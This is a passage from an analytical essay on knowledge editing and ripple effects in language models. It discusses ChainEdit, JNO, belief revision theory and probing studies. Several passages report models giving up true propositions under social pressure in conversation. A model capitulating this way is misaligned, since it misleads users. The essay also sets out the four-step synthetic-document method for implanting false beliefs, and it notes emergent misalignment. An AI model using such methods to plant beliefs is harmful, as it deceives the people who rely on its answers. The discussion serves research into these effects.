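If an edit doesn't spread on its own, a program can work out the consequences and edit those too. ChainEdit does this with a list of rules. To build the list, Dong and colleagues searched Wikidata for relations that regularly go together and found 3,120 candidate rules. They asked a language model whether each rule was true in general and kept about 180. One rule might be that the First Lady of the United States is the president's wife.

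Suppose someone edits a model so that it names Donald Trump as president. ChainEdit finds the rule that the president's wife is First Lady, then queries the model for the name of Trump's wife. The model outputs "Melania Trump", and ChainEdit writes two facts into the weights together, that Trump is president and that Melania Trump is First Lady.

With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, ChainEdit raised logical generalization on RippleEdits from 18.6% to 58.7%. The proportion of successful edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, mainly because MEMIT has trouble editing several facts about the same subject at once. A corrected version of MEMIT avoided most of this loss. Dong and colleagues also repeated the test using only questions whose intermediate facts the model knew. The corrected MEMIT scored 19.5% without ChainEdit and 71.0% with it, so missing background knowledge did not explain the low score without ChainEdit.

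Editing several related facts together can cause damage when their subjects have similar keys but need very different values. Suppose two subjects have the keys (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.14), about 0.14 apart, and need the new values (0, 1) and (1, 0), about 1.4 apart. The matrix then has to magnify the difference between the keys tenfold, which is likely to disturb other facts with nearby keys. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured such damage in GPT-J and found that edits disturbed about 65% of the related facts that should have stayed the same, averaged over five existing methods.

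Their own method, JNO, chooses all the new values together before it changes any weights. It looks for values that

- make the model likely to give each new answer;
- stay close to the old values, especially for subjects whose keys resemble those of facts to be kept;
- stay close to one another for subjects with similar keys.

JNO also rejects an edit if the chosen values don't make the new answers likely enough, and it rejected about 4% of the edits in a test on Llama 3. In that test, it scored 72.1% on logical generalization, compared with 60.5% for AlphaEdit, and 72.4% on relation specificity, compared with 55.7%.

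AlphaEdit scored 60.5% in Huang and colleagues' comparison, far above the 21.0% that Park and colleagues found. There, every method also wrote in the neighbouring facts that ought to change. The two experiments differed in other ways, but AlphaEdit probably scored higher mainly because it was given these extra facts to write, not because it had become better at spreading a fact.

### Integration or bookkeeping

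Whether ChainEdit makes a model more integrated depends on what one counts as the system. The model, the list of rules and the editing program together are clearly better integrated than the model alone, because a change to one fact now leads to changes in others. But within the weights, the fact about the new First Lady may be just another separate entry, because the editing program derived it, with some help from the model, and then stored it there.

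The composition scores support this less flattering description. If ChainEdit had connected the new fact to the model's other knowledge, the model should also have improved on questions that no rule covered. With MEMIT, accuracy on composition rose only from 34.3% to 37.4%. When Dong and colleagues edited the facts with LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, it rose more, from 41.7% to 51.0%. So there may be some wider benefit, though a few of the derived facts may have been the answers to composition questions.

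In another experiment, they put the second fact that a composition question requires into the prompt and left the edited fact in the weights. Without ChainEdit, accuracy on composition then rose from 33.2% to 68.4%. The model could thus use an edited fact as a premise fairly well when the other premise was in the prompt, but it couldn't reliably combine two facts from its weights. Logical generalization rose less, from 19.3% to 33.1%, so supplying the missing premise wasn't enough for the model to apply the rule.

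ChainEdit stores its conclusions, as people also do. Someone who hears about a new president may work out who the First Lady will be and afterwards remember it as a separate fact. Storing conclusions is therefore not enough reason to dismiss ChainEdit as bookkeeping. The model also contributes to the inference, since it helps to select the rules and supplies the name of the president's wife.

The difference should appear when the first fact changes again. A person who learns that the report about the new president was false will normally also give up the conclusion about the First Lady. ChainEdit leaves no record in the weights that one fact was the reason for the other. If a researcher reversed only the first edit, using ROME for example, the model would probably go on naming Melania Trump as First Lady. Running ChainEdit again might correct this, but the program would again be inferring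 the consequence for the model. Dong and colleagues restored the original model after each edit, so their experiments don't test what happens to a derived fact when its premise is withdrawn.

There is also a practical limit to editing in every derived fact, since each can have consequences of its own. Dong and colleagues warn that the number of edits may grow exponentially as the list of rules gets longer. A system that had to write down every consequence in advance could never finish, whereas a well-integrated thinker can work out most of them when a question comes up.

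## What a rational update would change and what an edit changes instead

A missing consequence counts against an edited model only if the edit had that consequence. Test-writers can easily ask for too much, as the benchmark did when it required an edit making Valerie Hobson Australian to make her husband Australian too. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve open problems with editing, many of this sort. It points out that editing a model amounts to revising beliefs, and philosophers have argued for decades about how a rational person should do that.

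The classical account, known as AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, treats beliefs as a set of sentences that has to stay consistent. When a new sentence contradicts the set, a rational person gives up enough old sentences to make the rest consistent with it, then adds it. An edited model can fail to give up an old belief, as when it names Jane as Tom's wife but still names Tom as Mary's husband. It can also give up an old belief without adding a new one, as when it answers "unknown" after an edit. The hard part is choosing which old sentences to give up. AGM theorists advise giving up those with the least explanatory power and informational value, but Hase and colleagues note that no single theory has won acceptance.

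### What a new fact implies

The implications of a new fact depend on what one already believes. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple should be evidence that all ravens are black. The strength of this evidence depends on how many objects are still unobserved. Suppose every raven so far has been black, and each remaining object has an independent 10% chance of being a raven of another colour. If only one object remains and it is a green apple, the probability that all ravens are black rises from 90% to 100%. If twenty remain, observing the apple raises the probability only from 12.2% to 13.5%. Two people who disagree about how many objects remain can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same apple.

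A surprising answer from an edited model may therefore come from poor revision or from unusual background beliefs. Hase and colleagues say they know of no editing study that took the model's background beliefs into account. This is slightly unfair to Cohen and colleagues, who checked that their models knew the other facts each question needed. But their check only helps when the new fact and the old ones together determine the answer, not when the new fact merely makes another fact more likely.

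Some edits leave open what else would be true. If a model is edited to say that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, the edit doesn't settle whether both are American, both are Canadian, or both have some third nationality. Quine raised the same difficulty about two composers. According to Rieger's *Was Quine right about subjunctive conditionals?* (2017), he doubted that any coherent theory could decide between "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian" and "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Verdi would have been French".

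The truth of such sentences depends, on the two leading theories, on the possible worlds most similar to the actual one, and here a world with two Italians ties with a world with two Frenchmen. On David Lewis's theory, such a sentence is true only if its second half is true in all the most similar worlds, so both sentences are false. Robert Stalnaker's theory requires a single most similar world, and the tie leaves none, so neither sentence is definitely true or false. Lewis also conceded that similarity depends on which respects people think important.

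After the edit about Obama and Trudeau, then, a benchmark can't give one right answer to "Obama's nationality is". It can still test something, though. If each man has exactly one nationality, the edited model should satisfy

p(Obama is from c) = p(Trudeau is from c)

for every country c. A model that remains nearly certain that Obama is American and Trudeau Canadian has failed, whichever world one prefers. Hase and colleagues make a good case against fixed answers, but it is a much weaker case against testing for coherence.

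Edits also lack context. Most editing methods receive only a prompt and a new completion, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", without the source or evidence a person would want before believing the claim. It is also unclear whether the tower moved or was never in Seattle, and so whether old photographs of it there are genuine. Similarly, an edit that replaces the name of someone's husband could correct a mistake or report a remarriage, and after a remarriage the old fact is still true of the past.

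### The web of belief

This fits Quine's picture of knowledge as a web of belief. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he describes our beliefs as a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When experience conflicts with our beliefs, we have to revise some of them, and because they are logically connected, revising one means revising others. But we have "much latitude of choice" about which ones. We can keep any belief if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere, for example by dismissing the experience as a hallucination. In practice we tend to change as little as possible, so if something about the brick houses on Elm Street surprises us, we revise our beliefs about those houses and not about physics.

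Even with this latitude, a rational update has to change other beliefs too. Someone who accepts that Prince has a sibling called Nicholas Carminowe could refuse to conclude that Carminowe has a sibling called Prince only by giving up the symmetry of "sibling", which is a far more drastic change. Testing a model on the reversal is therefore fair, but insisting on one particular answer is less fair where several revisions would be about equally small.

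The consequences of an edit are hardest to work out when it changes a central belief. If a model is edited to say that the Moon is made of cheese, for example, it is unclear whether it should also say that the Apollo astronauts brought cheese home and that somebody lied about it. Hase and colleagues would like to test editing methods on such extreme cases, but nobody can say what the right answers would be. Ordinary benchmarks have a milder form of this problem because nearly all of them replace a truth with a falsehood, which usually conflicts with more of what the model has learned than a correction would.

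Quine's picture also suggests that a thinker will give up central beliefs less readily than peripheral ones. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for such resistance in eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. They pressed the models to abandon five well-established propositions, including that 2 + 2 = 4, without giving specific evidence against the propositions. Some of the older models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after agreeing that they and the user were friends who should trust each other. Some newer models held out longer, but the researchers still got models to reverse these commitments or suspend judgment.

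This is some evidence that the models lack a protected core. But Sokol and colleagues didn't compare these propositions with peripheral ones, which the models might have abandoned sooner. They also applied pressure only in conversation, which left the weights unchanged, so a model that conceded the point about Barcelona would presumably name Madrid again in the next conversation.

### Whether a model owes coherence at all

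In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether norms of rationality apply to language models. They argue that these norms no more apply to a model trained only to predict text than to a toaster, even if the model represents the world internally, because its task is to match its training text, and that text contradicts itself. In their view, the norms do apply if developers also train the model to be truthful, because its internal states are then supposed to be true, and contradictory states can't all be true.

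For degrees of belief, they rely on an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model gives both a claim and its negation a probability of 0.6. One way to score accuracy is to add the squared distances from the truth, which is 1 for the true sentence and 0 for the false one. The model's error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever sentence is true. With 0.5 for each, the error would have been 0.50. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better whatever the facts are, so anyone who aims at the truth has a reason to be coherent.

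On this view, an edit is neither rational nor irrational. It happens to the model from outside and isn't a response to evidence. Coherence norms still apply to the state that results, however the model got there. This takes some of the force out of the complaint about missing sources, because one can ask whether an edited model's beliefs fit together without deciding whether it should have accepted the new one. (Even a thinker to whom the norms apply need not chase every consequence. Hase and colleagues point out that an agent shouldn't spend all its time keeping its beliefs coherent at the expense of its other goals.)

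Much of the evidence from experiments on ripple effects comes from GPT-2 and GPT-J, which had no training in truthfulness. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, standards of coherence didn't apply to these models, so their failures weren't irrational. The failures still help to describe which connections exist among a model's facts, but they are much less useful as evidence of a thinker falling short of standards that apply to it.

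### A comparison with an exact Bayesian reasoner

Hase and colleagues tried to avoid disputes about consequences by inventing a world in which they could calculate the consequences. They took entities and ten relations from Wikidata, arranged the relations in five pairs, and made one relation in each pair depend on the other, so that where a person studied, for instance, affects their likely occupation. A program then generated a 204-million-token text covering 100,000 facts. Each fact was the subject of ten simple sentences, at least six of which stated it correctly. The researchers trained an 83-million-parameter transformer from scratch on this text, and it memorised more than 90% of the facts.

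The Bayesian reasoner learns from the same text by counting. If a relation has K possible objects, and n of the N sentences about a subject name a particular one, the reasoner gives that object a probability of (1 + n)/(K + N). To predict an occupation d, it averages over the places u where the person may have studied:

p(d | person) = Σ_u p(d | u) p(u | person).

Suppose 80% of the graduates of an architecture school are architects, compared with 5% of the graduates of another university. If Arthur Green attended the school with probability 0.95 and the university with probability 0.05, the probability that Green is an architect is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.76. An edit that swaps the two attendance probabilities reduces this to 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.09.

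The researchers edited the model with a method very similar to ROME and gave the reasoner the same new facts, with enough weight that it assigned each a probability of at least 95%. The table covers the edits that changed the reasoner's answer to the dependent question. Agreement is the proportion of questions on which the model and the reasoner gave the same answer, and error is the average difference between the model's probabilities and the reasoner's.

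| Question | Agreement before | Agreement after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Dependent fact, same subject | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Edited relation, another subject | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependent relation, another subject | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The fall from 0.97 to 0.01 could mean that the edits damaged the model, or that the model kept giving its old answers while the right answers changed. In one example, the researchers edited the model's information about where Grace Stone Coates had studied. The reasoner's best guess at her occupation changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model's answer did not change to match.

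It is less clear than the design suggests that the model should have revised Coates's occupation to match the new university. The training text had presumably called Coates a Hollywood producer at least six times, and a person who had read those sentences would probably still believe it after learning that Coates went to a different university. The Bayesian reasoner uses such sentences only to estimate what graduates of each university tend to do. That is correct in the invented world, where the program draws a new occupation for every sentence from a distribution that depends only on education. But a reader would have to work this out from the text, and might reasonably suppose instead that people have fixed occupations that some sentences get wrong, so the rational update again depends on background beliefs.

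The result also doesn't show that the model lost a connection it once had. Before the edit, the model may have agreed with the reasoner because it had memorised each occupation separately, without learning that education affects occupation. A good check would be to ask the model about someone whose education appears in the training text but whose occupation does not.

Hase and colleagues also measured whether the model's probabilities fit together logically. They took the edited sentence A, which has the form "s r o", and a random sentence B, and calculated how far the model departed from four equations:

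- p(o | "s r") = p(True | "s r o is")
- p(A) = 1 − p(not A)
- p(A and B) = p(A) p(B)
- p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) − p(A) p(B)

In the last three, p(A) is the probability that the model continues "A is" with "True". The equations for "and" and "or" hold only if A and B are independent, which is a fair assumption when B is random.

Over all edits, the average error for "not" went from 0.22 to 0.23, while the errors for "and" and "or" stayed at 0.34 and 0.21. The model had memorised sentences containing these words but apparently hadn't learned what the words mean, so it was about as incoherent before the edits as after them. We can't conclude from these figures that editing breaks logical connections, because the model had few of them to begin with.

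The equation with "True" is more informative, although its error was already 0.40 before the edits and rose to 0.52 after them. If Coates studied at San Salvador University, then the sentence "Coates studied at San Salvador University" is true, whatever else one believes. Yet the edited model completed the sentence with the new university and did not then label it true. Hofweber and colleagues propose measuring a model's degree of belief in p by asking "Is it the case that p?" and dividing the probability of assent by the total probability of assent or dissent. By a measure of this kind, the edit seems not to have produced the belief at all.

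An 83-million-parameter model is very small, and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger one might do better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable pre-trained models update their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' rule.

### One believer or many

Hase and colleagues give three possible reasons an edit fails to spread: the editing method may be at fault, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be modelling its training text instead of maintaining consistent beliefs. They have good reason to suspect the method, because a few training steps that make one completion more likely are much like ordinary next-token prediction, and that training never required the model to revise a belief.

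If the model is imitating its training text, it is unclear whose beliefs an edit changes, because many people with conflicting opinions wrote that text. On a view that Hase and colleagues take from Jacob Andreas, a model simulates whichever writer the context suggests, and only the simulated writers, not the model itself, have beliefs. An edit made with one bare prompt might then change what one simulated writer believes without changing what the others believe.

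Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) provide some evidence on this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and tested false claims that these people would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light. To check whether the model also represented these claims as true internally, they trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. They scaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

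Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers made the model adopt the character's identity 98.4% of the time, but raised the scores of the outdated claims by only 0.05. A more thorough form of character training raised them by 0.12. The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. It raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities and their perpetrators by 0.28.

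These results count against the idea that a model is only its characters, since something inside it kept separating true claims from false ones while its answers changed. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track a related property, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. The study suggests testing an edit by checking whether the new fact scores as true on such a probe and whether the model still gives it when playing a different character who ought to know it.

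Simulation probably doesn't explain most failures in ripple tests, though. The questions and the edits are written in a similar plain style, so little in the text would prompt the model to switch characters between them. A program wrote the text for the 83-million-parameter model, so the noise in its sentences didn't come from rival authors the model could imitate.

### Changes that follow storage

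The effects of an edit seem to depend heavily on how the model stores its other facts. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, studied this by means of gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability has one entry for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the probability would change if that parameter changed slightly. It therefore indicates which parameters the answer depends on. For a fact x with question q_x and answer a_x, and a related fact y, their measure is

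GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇_θ P_θ(a_x | q_x), ∇_θ P_θ(a_y | q_y)).

The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose three facts have the gradients (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). Whatever the facts mean, a small step along the first gradient that raises the probability of the first answer by 0.05 also raises that of the second by 0.04 and leaves that of the third unchanged.

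Gradient similarity predicted the effects of real edits quite well, even though such edits are not small steps along a gradient. Qin and colleagues used ROME and MEMIT to edit GPT-2 XL and a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. On RippleEdits questions whose answers should change, the right answers gained more when the gradients were more similar, with correlations as high as 0.85. They found no significant correlation for questions whose answers should stay the same. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that shared storage causes the spread.

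After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". An edit that makes a model more confident of a claim should make it less confident of the claim's denial, but across pairs of original and negated sentences, the two likelihoods rose almost in step and the gradients were very similar. The paper's abstract associates its failure cases with very low gradient similarity, but its results for negation show the opposite.

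The models also tended to give the new answer, "Syria", when the prompt was about the language DiCaprio speaks. Qin and colleagues count "Arabic" as the correct answer, which is another doubtful consequence, since an American actor could become a Syrian citizen without learning Arabic. But "Syria" is wrong either way, because it isn't a language. Gradient similarity was much higher for "Syria" than for "Arabic".

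Baichuan, a model for Chinese and English, also performed poorly when the edit was in one language and the question in the other, and the gradient similarities were mostly near zero. A sentence and its translation state the same fact, so neither background beliefs nor rival possible worlds can justify this failure.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, found that a simpler measure predicts how much editing one fact disturbs another better than gradient similarity does. Before any edit, they compare the model's activity for the two facts at the end of each subject's name, in a single middle layer. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between this similarity and the size of the change in the other fact ranged from 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity. They chose pairs of facts covering a wide range of effects,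 which probably raised all these figures. They also counted any change, good or bad, while Qin and colleagues looked at gains for the right answers. The result fits the way ROME's changes spill over to subjects with overlapping keys.

An edit can disturb facts that are unrelated to it. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, report that edits mainly affect facts with similar internal representations, even when the facts have no factual link, and that a leading editing method severely affected 16.51% of unrelated facts. Huang and colleagues add that this coupling between facts can also help if the neighbouring fact should change in a compatible way.

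Spreading through shared storage could still be a form of inferential integration. Any system that draws consequences must do so by some physical means, and Kim and colleagues' successful models apparently used shared storage to reverse facts. The DiCaprio example goes wrong because the storage isn't sensitive enough to the word "not". A successful ripple is therefore weak evidence of integration on its own, since the answer may have changed only because it is close to the edited fact. The evidence would be much stronger if the edit also made the model reject the new fact's negation and left unchanged any neighbouring claims that don't follow from the new fact.

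## When a newly taught fact does spread to its consequences

Most edits in the ripple tests gave a model one bare sentence that contradicted its pre-training. People usually get more context. They hear about a new president, for example, from several sources, along with the background and other people's reactions. Language models that learn a fact with similar context get its consequences right more often than edited models do, but it is harder to tell whether they inferred those consequences or the training text had already stated them.

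### Facts in a hierarchy

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of texts with putting the same texts in its context, just before the question. For each question, the researchers checked to which of several answers the model assigned the highest probability, without listing the answers in the prompt.

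Two of their datasets contain isolated facts: the invented celebrities and the nonsense comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", that also appear in Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiments. Another dataset contains connected facts. The researchers took 110 real categories of animals and objects, and their properties, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". They then put the facts into 2,200 short articles. The tests include reversals, such as inferring "abmes include gruds" from "gruds are a type of abmes", and syllogisms, such as concluding that gruds are rony because gruds are abmes and abmes are rony.

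On the celebrity questions, the fine-tuned model almost never picked the right name out of four, although random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. It tended to pick names it had been trained to produce, whatever the description. With all the texts in context, the model got nearly every question right. On the nonsense comparisons, it also did better with the texts in context than after fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. In the hierarchy, fine-tuning alone was enough for the model to do better than chance on reversals, but it did better still with the texts in context.

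Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts in the hierarchy give the model a second way to reach the answer, "associatively if not logically". Suppose the texts state that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, and the question is what eagles are a type of. If the model links wings with birds, it can get from eagles to wings to birds without reversing the first statement. Having wings doesn't prove that eagles are birds, since bats have wings too.

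The design of the tests makes this suggestion more plausible. In the hierarchy, each wrong answer was true of something else, so a model that merely links gruds with abmes more strongly than with other categories will choose correctly. Such links help less with the nonsense comparisons, where the model has to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". Both options contain the same two nouns, and the wrong one shares the word "more" with the training sentence. The hierarchy may therefore have been easier to reverse partly because a model could answer its questions by association alone.

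The articles may also have given the model some practice in the reverse direction. An article of 4 to 20 sentences can mention eagles first and birds later, so the model must predict "birds" in a text about eagles even if no single sentence mentions them in that order. The same may be true of Kim and colleagues' invented families. When the researchers split the articles into single sentences, the fine-tuned model sometimes did worse, as we would expect if sentence order had helped.

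Association could also explain some of the success with syllogisms. In a separate set of 69 syllogisms, fine-tuning again gave scores above chance, but scores were much higher when the same information was given in context. From "all troff are glon" and "all glon are yomp", it follows that all troff are yomp, and a model can get this right just by linking "troff" to "glon" and "glon" to "yomp". If both premises say "some" instead of "all", nothing follows, and a model that makes the same links will draw a false conclusion.

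The hardest test in the hierarchy used categories for which the training texts gave only the parent category, so the model had to infer everything else from that. The fine-tuned model did poorly, which fits the idea that its other successes depended on extra clues. But putting the texts in context hardly helped either, so these questions may have been too hard for the model.

A fact can be inferentially integrated even if the model doesn't reach its consequences by proof. If learning that birds include eagles reliably makes a model accept that eagles are birds, but not that bats are birds, then the fact has spread to the right place. But a model that linked eagles to birds only through wings would wrongly accept that bats are birds too, and the researchers didn't choose the wrong answers in their test to catch that kind of mistake.

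### Adding inferences to the training data

Because models often reason better about texts in their context than about texts they were trained on, Lampinen and colleagues had a language model draw inferences from training texts in its context and added the results to the training data. They used one prompt to get rephrasings and reversals of each sentence, with the example that "trillips are taller than zax" implies that zax are shorter than trillips. In another prompt, they included the whole training set and asked the model for everything that follows from one document combined with the rest.

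After fine-tuning on the enlarged data, the model reversed the facts about celebrities almost perfectly. In many of the hierarchy tests, it did better than when it was given the original texts in context. Even its answers to simple rephrasings of trained facts improved. A smaller version of Gemini, which sometimes did worse with the texts in context than after ordinary fine-tuning, also benefited from the added data.

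This closes much of the gap, but the additions include reversed sentences, so a model that passes the reversal test may have been trained on the answer. The procedure resembles ChainEdit but uses a language model instead of a list of rules, and it is similarly unclear what would happen to a stored conclusion if the original fact changed. Still, the conclusions here come from a language model's own reasoning, and Lampinen and colleagues cite the psychologist Tania Lombrozo's point that thinking can improve performance without new information from outside.

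The additions helped more when each sentence was a separate training example than when a fact and its rephrasings appeared in the same document. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that once the first version is in context, the second is easy to predict, which leaves little error for training to correct. A model can therefore learn very little from a consequence that comes right after the fact it follows from.

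### A false fact in 40,000 documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught models false facts by synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many varied machine-written documents that all presuppose a chosen claim. One of their 24 false claims was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (177°C). The method has four steps:

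1. A description several paragraphs long sets out a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and possible implications.
2. A language model lists kinds of documents, such as textbooks and news articles, and then ideas for particular documents of each kind.
3. It writes the documents, which are about 500 tokens long on average, then criticises and revises them.
4. The researchers fine-tune the target model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

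The web texts and a marker at the start of each synthetic document make the model less likely to mention cakes in unrelated conversations. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B.

Slocum and colleagues compared this method with AlphaEdit, which writes individual associations into the weights, and with prompts containing arguments for the false claim. They first tested generality, meaning whether a model applied the claim to questions that didn't mention it. For the claim about cakes, they asked models to write code for a smart oven, to discuss temperature-related safety rules for commercial bakeries, and to estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one.

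The models trained on the documents and the prompted models often answered in line with the false claims, but the models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. The comparison slightly disadvantages AlphaEdit, which works best with short statements about a single subject. The researchers had to break each long description into many such statements, some of which, like "The amendment passed by 52%-48%", make little sense alone. But giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each statement didn't reliably help.

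The trained models and the prompted ones responded differently when their false claims were challenged. One claim was that Kansas voters approved a 2022 constitutional amendment removing protections for abortion rights, when in fact they rejected it. The researchers told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In the printed examples, the model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model answered that it had failed. More reasoning made little difference to implanted claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers. In one example, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still chose 450°F.

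Like Sturgeon and colleagues, the researchers used a truth probe. For most kinds of claim, the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. This is encouraging because edited models often keep the old fact alongside the new one. But prompting had much the same effect on the probe's classifications, and the prompted models stopped asserting the claims under pressure, so the result is weak evidence of a lasting change. In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained a probe to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. It detected most of the falsehoods but missed all five about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events.

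Claims that contradicted basic knowledge stayed brittle, in that a model could use them in one task and reject them in another. For example, a model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the false law to solve physics problems. But when asked to find the error in a text that stated the false law, it could identify the law as the error.

### What the documents already state

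We can credit a model with inferring a consequence only if its training documents didn't state that consequence. This is hard to establish for 40,000 documents, especially because the description they are based on includes some of the claim's implications.

Another false claim was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices that fit ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether a master's course in finance should require more psychology, the trained model recommended it. It cited a researcher, a study of 14 million trades and a hedge fund whose predictions had improved by 23%, all of which are invented and appear in the original description. The description doesn't mention university courses, so the recommendation may be a real inference. It may also come from one of the documents, or from the common view that psychology is useful to traders.

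The scoring of indirect questions adds to the difficulty because it favours answers that repeat details of the story over answers that use the story without mentioning it. The grading instructions required specific evidence of the false claim, which is a sensible precaution against counting vague remarks. But a model might estimate a high maintenance budget because it assumes hotter ovens, and get no credit because it never mentions 450°F. Another might get credit for mentioning 450°F even if the temperature had no effect on its estimate. Models trained in this way also bring up the implanted topic somewhat more often than before, even with the web texts and the marker, which could raise their scores without any inference.

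In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the description. Variety made little difference on direct questions but greatly improved performance on indirect ones. They conclude that varied documents force the claim to connect with what the model has already learned. That may be right, but more varied documents probably also state more of the consequences, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. A better test would remove every mention of, for example, wear on ovens from the documents and then ask the model for the maintenance budget.

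Questions in other languages provide cleaner evidence. The trained models gave the false answers about as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean as in English. The documents were all in English, so the models can't have copied these answers word for word. Edits to the bilingual model Baichuan, by contrast, had mostly failed to carry over from one language to the other. But a translated question is still about the same fact, so the trained models' results show that the fact isn't tied to its wording and leave open how far a model draws further conclusions from it.

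An experiment with warnings suggests otherwise. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Anyone who accepted the notice should have discounted the rest of the document, but the warnings reduced belief only in the most outlandish claims and had little or no effect on the others. When shown such documents and asked directly whether they were trustworthy, the models easily recognised that they were false, yet training on the same documents still made them believe the claims. Much of what looks like integration here may therefore be an effect of repetition, which persists even when the documents include a reason to disbelieve them.

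### Facts that a model can build on

Whether a newly taught fact spreads to its consequences may depend partly on how the model already stored related facts. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) distinguishes active facts, which help a model learn something new, from inert facts, which the model can recall but not build on in a given task.

To tell them apart, the researchers make up new facts that follow the pattern of old ones. A model's weights already encode the continents of many places. The researchers replace each continent with a random animal, so that Europe becomes "crab" and Asia becomes "zebra", and fine-tune the model to give "crab" for Paris and "zebra" for Tokyo. The prompts present this as fiction, with sentences about an emblem in a novel, and never mention continents. The researchers then test whether the model gives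 "crab" for Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning data. It can do this only if fine-tuning used something that Paris and Munich share.

Mehri and Schütze expected this to depend on how easily a simple formula can read the continent from the model's internal activity. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the activity at the last token of each place name and reduced it to a list of 16 numbers, z. A linear probe then assigns probabilities to the continents by

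softmax(Wz + b),

where W is a matrix, b a list of constants, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The researchers fitted the probe on some of the fine-tuning places and tested it on others, so it couldn't succeed by memorising them.

A model could recall facts that such a probe can't read. Suppose it represents each place with only two numbers. If European places have (2, 1) and (3, 0) and Asian ones have (−2, 1) and (−3, 0), the sign of the first number separates them, and a new place can be sorted in the same way. If European places instead have (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and Asian ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no straight line separates the two groups. A network with several layers can still recall the continent of all four places, but it will probably be harder to attach a single new label to Europe by fine-tuning.

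The researchers tested eleven models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on 70 relations, such as the city of a company's headquarters. Every model learned all the animals it was trained on. The table gives the correlations with success on the subjects left out of training, calculated across the relations within each model.

| Measure before fine-tuning | Correlation by itself | With the other measure held constant |
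|---|---|---|
| How well a linear probe reads the answers | 0.87–0.92 | 0.79–0.86 |
| How well the model recalls the answers | 0.63–0.74 | 0.40–0.58 |

The probe's correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 when the researchers also controlled for the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects occur in a large collection of pre-training text. The probe also predicted some of the fine-tuned models' errors. If a model wrongly answered "zebra" for Munich, for example, the probe often ranked the corresponding continent, Asia, high. The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers.

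This is not very surprising, because fitting the probe and fine-tuning the model both involve learning to sort the same places into the same groups, so the same things may well make both easy. The weaker result for recall matters more to the study of ripple effects. Cohen and colleagues, like Zhong and colleagues, checked only that a model could recall the background facts a question needed. If some of these facts were inert, a model could have recalled them all and still been unable to use the inert ones with a new fact.

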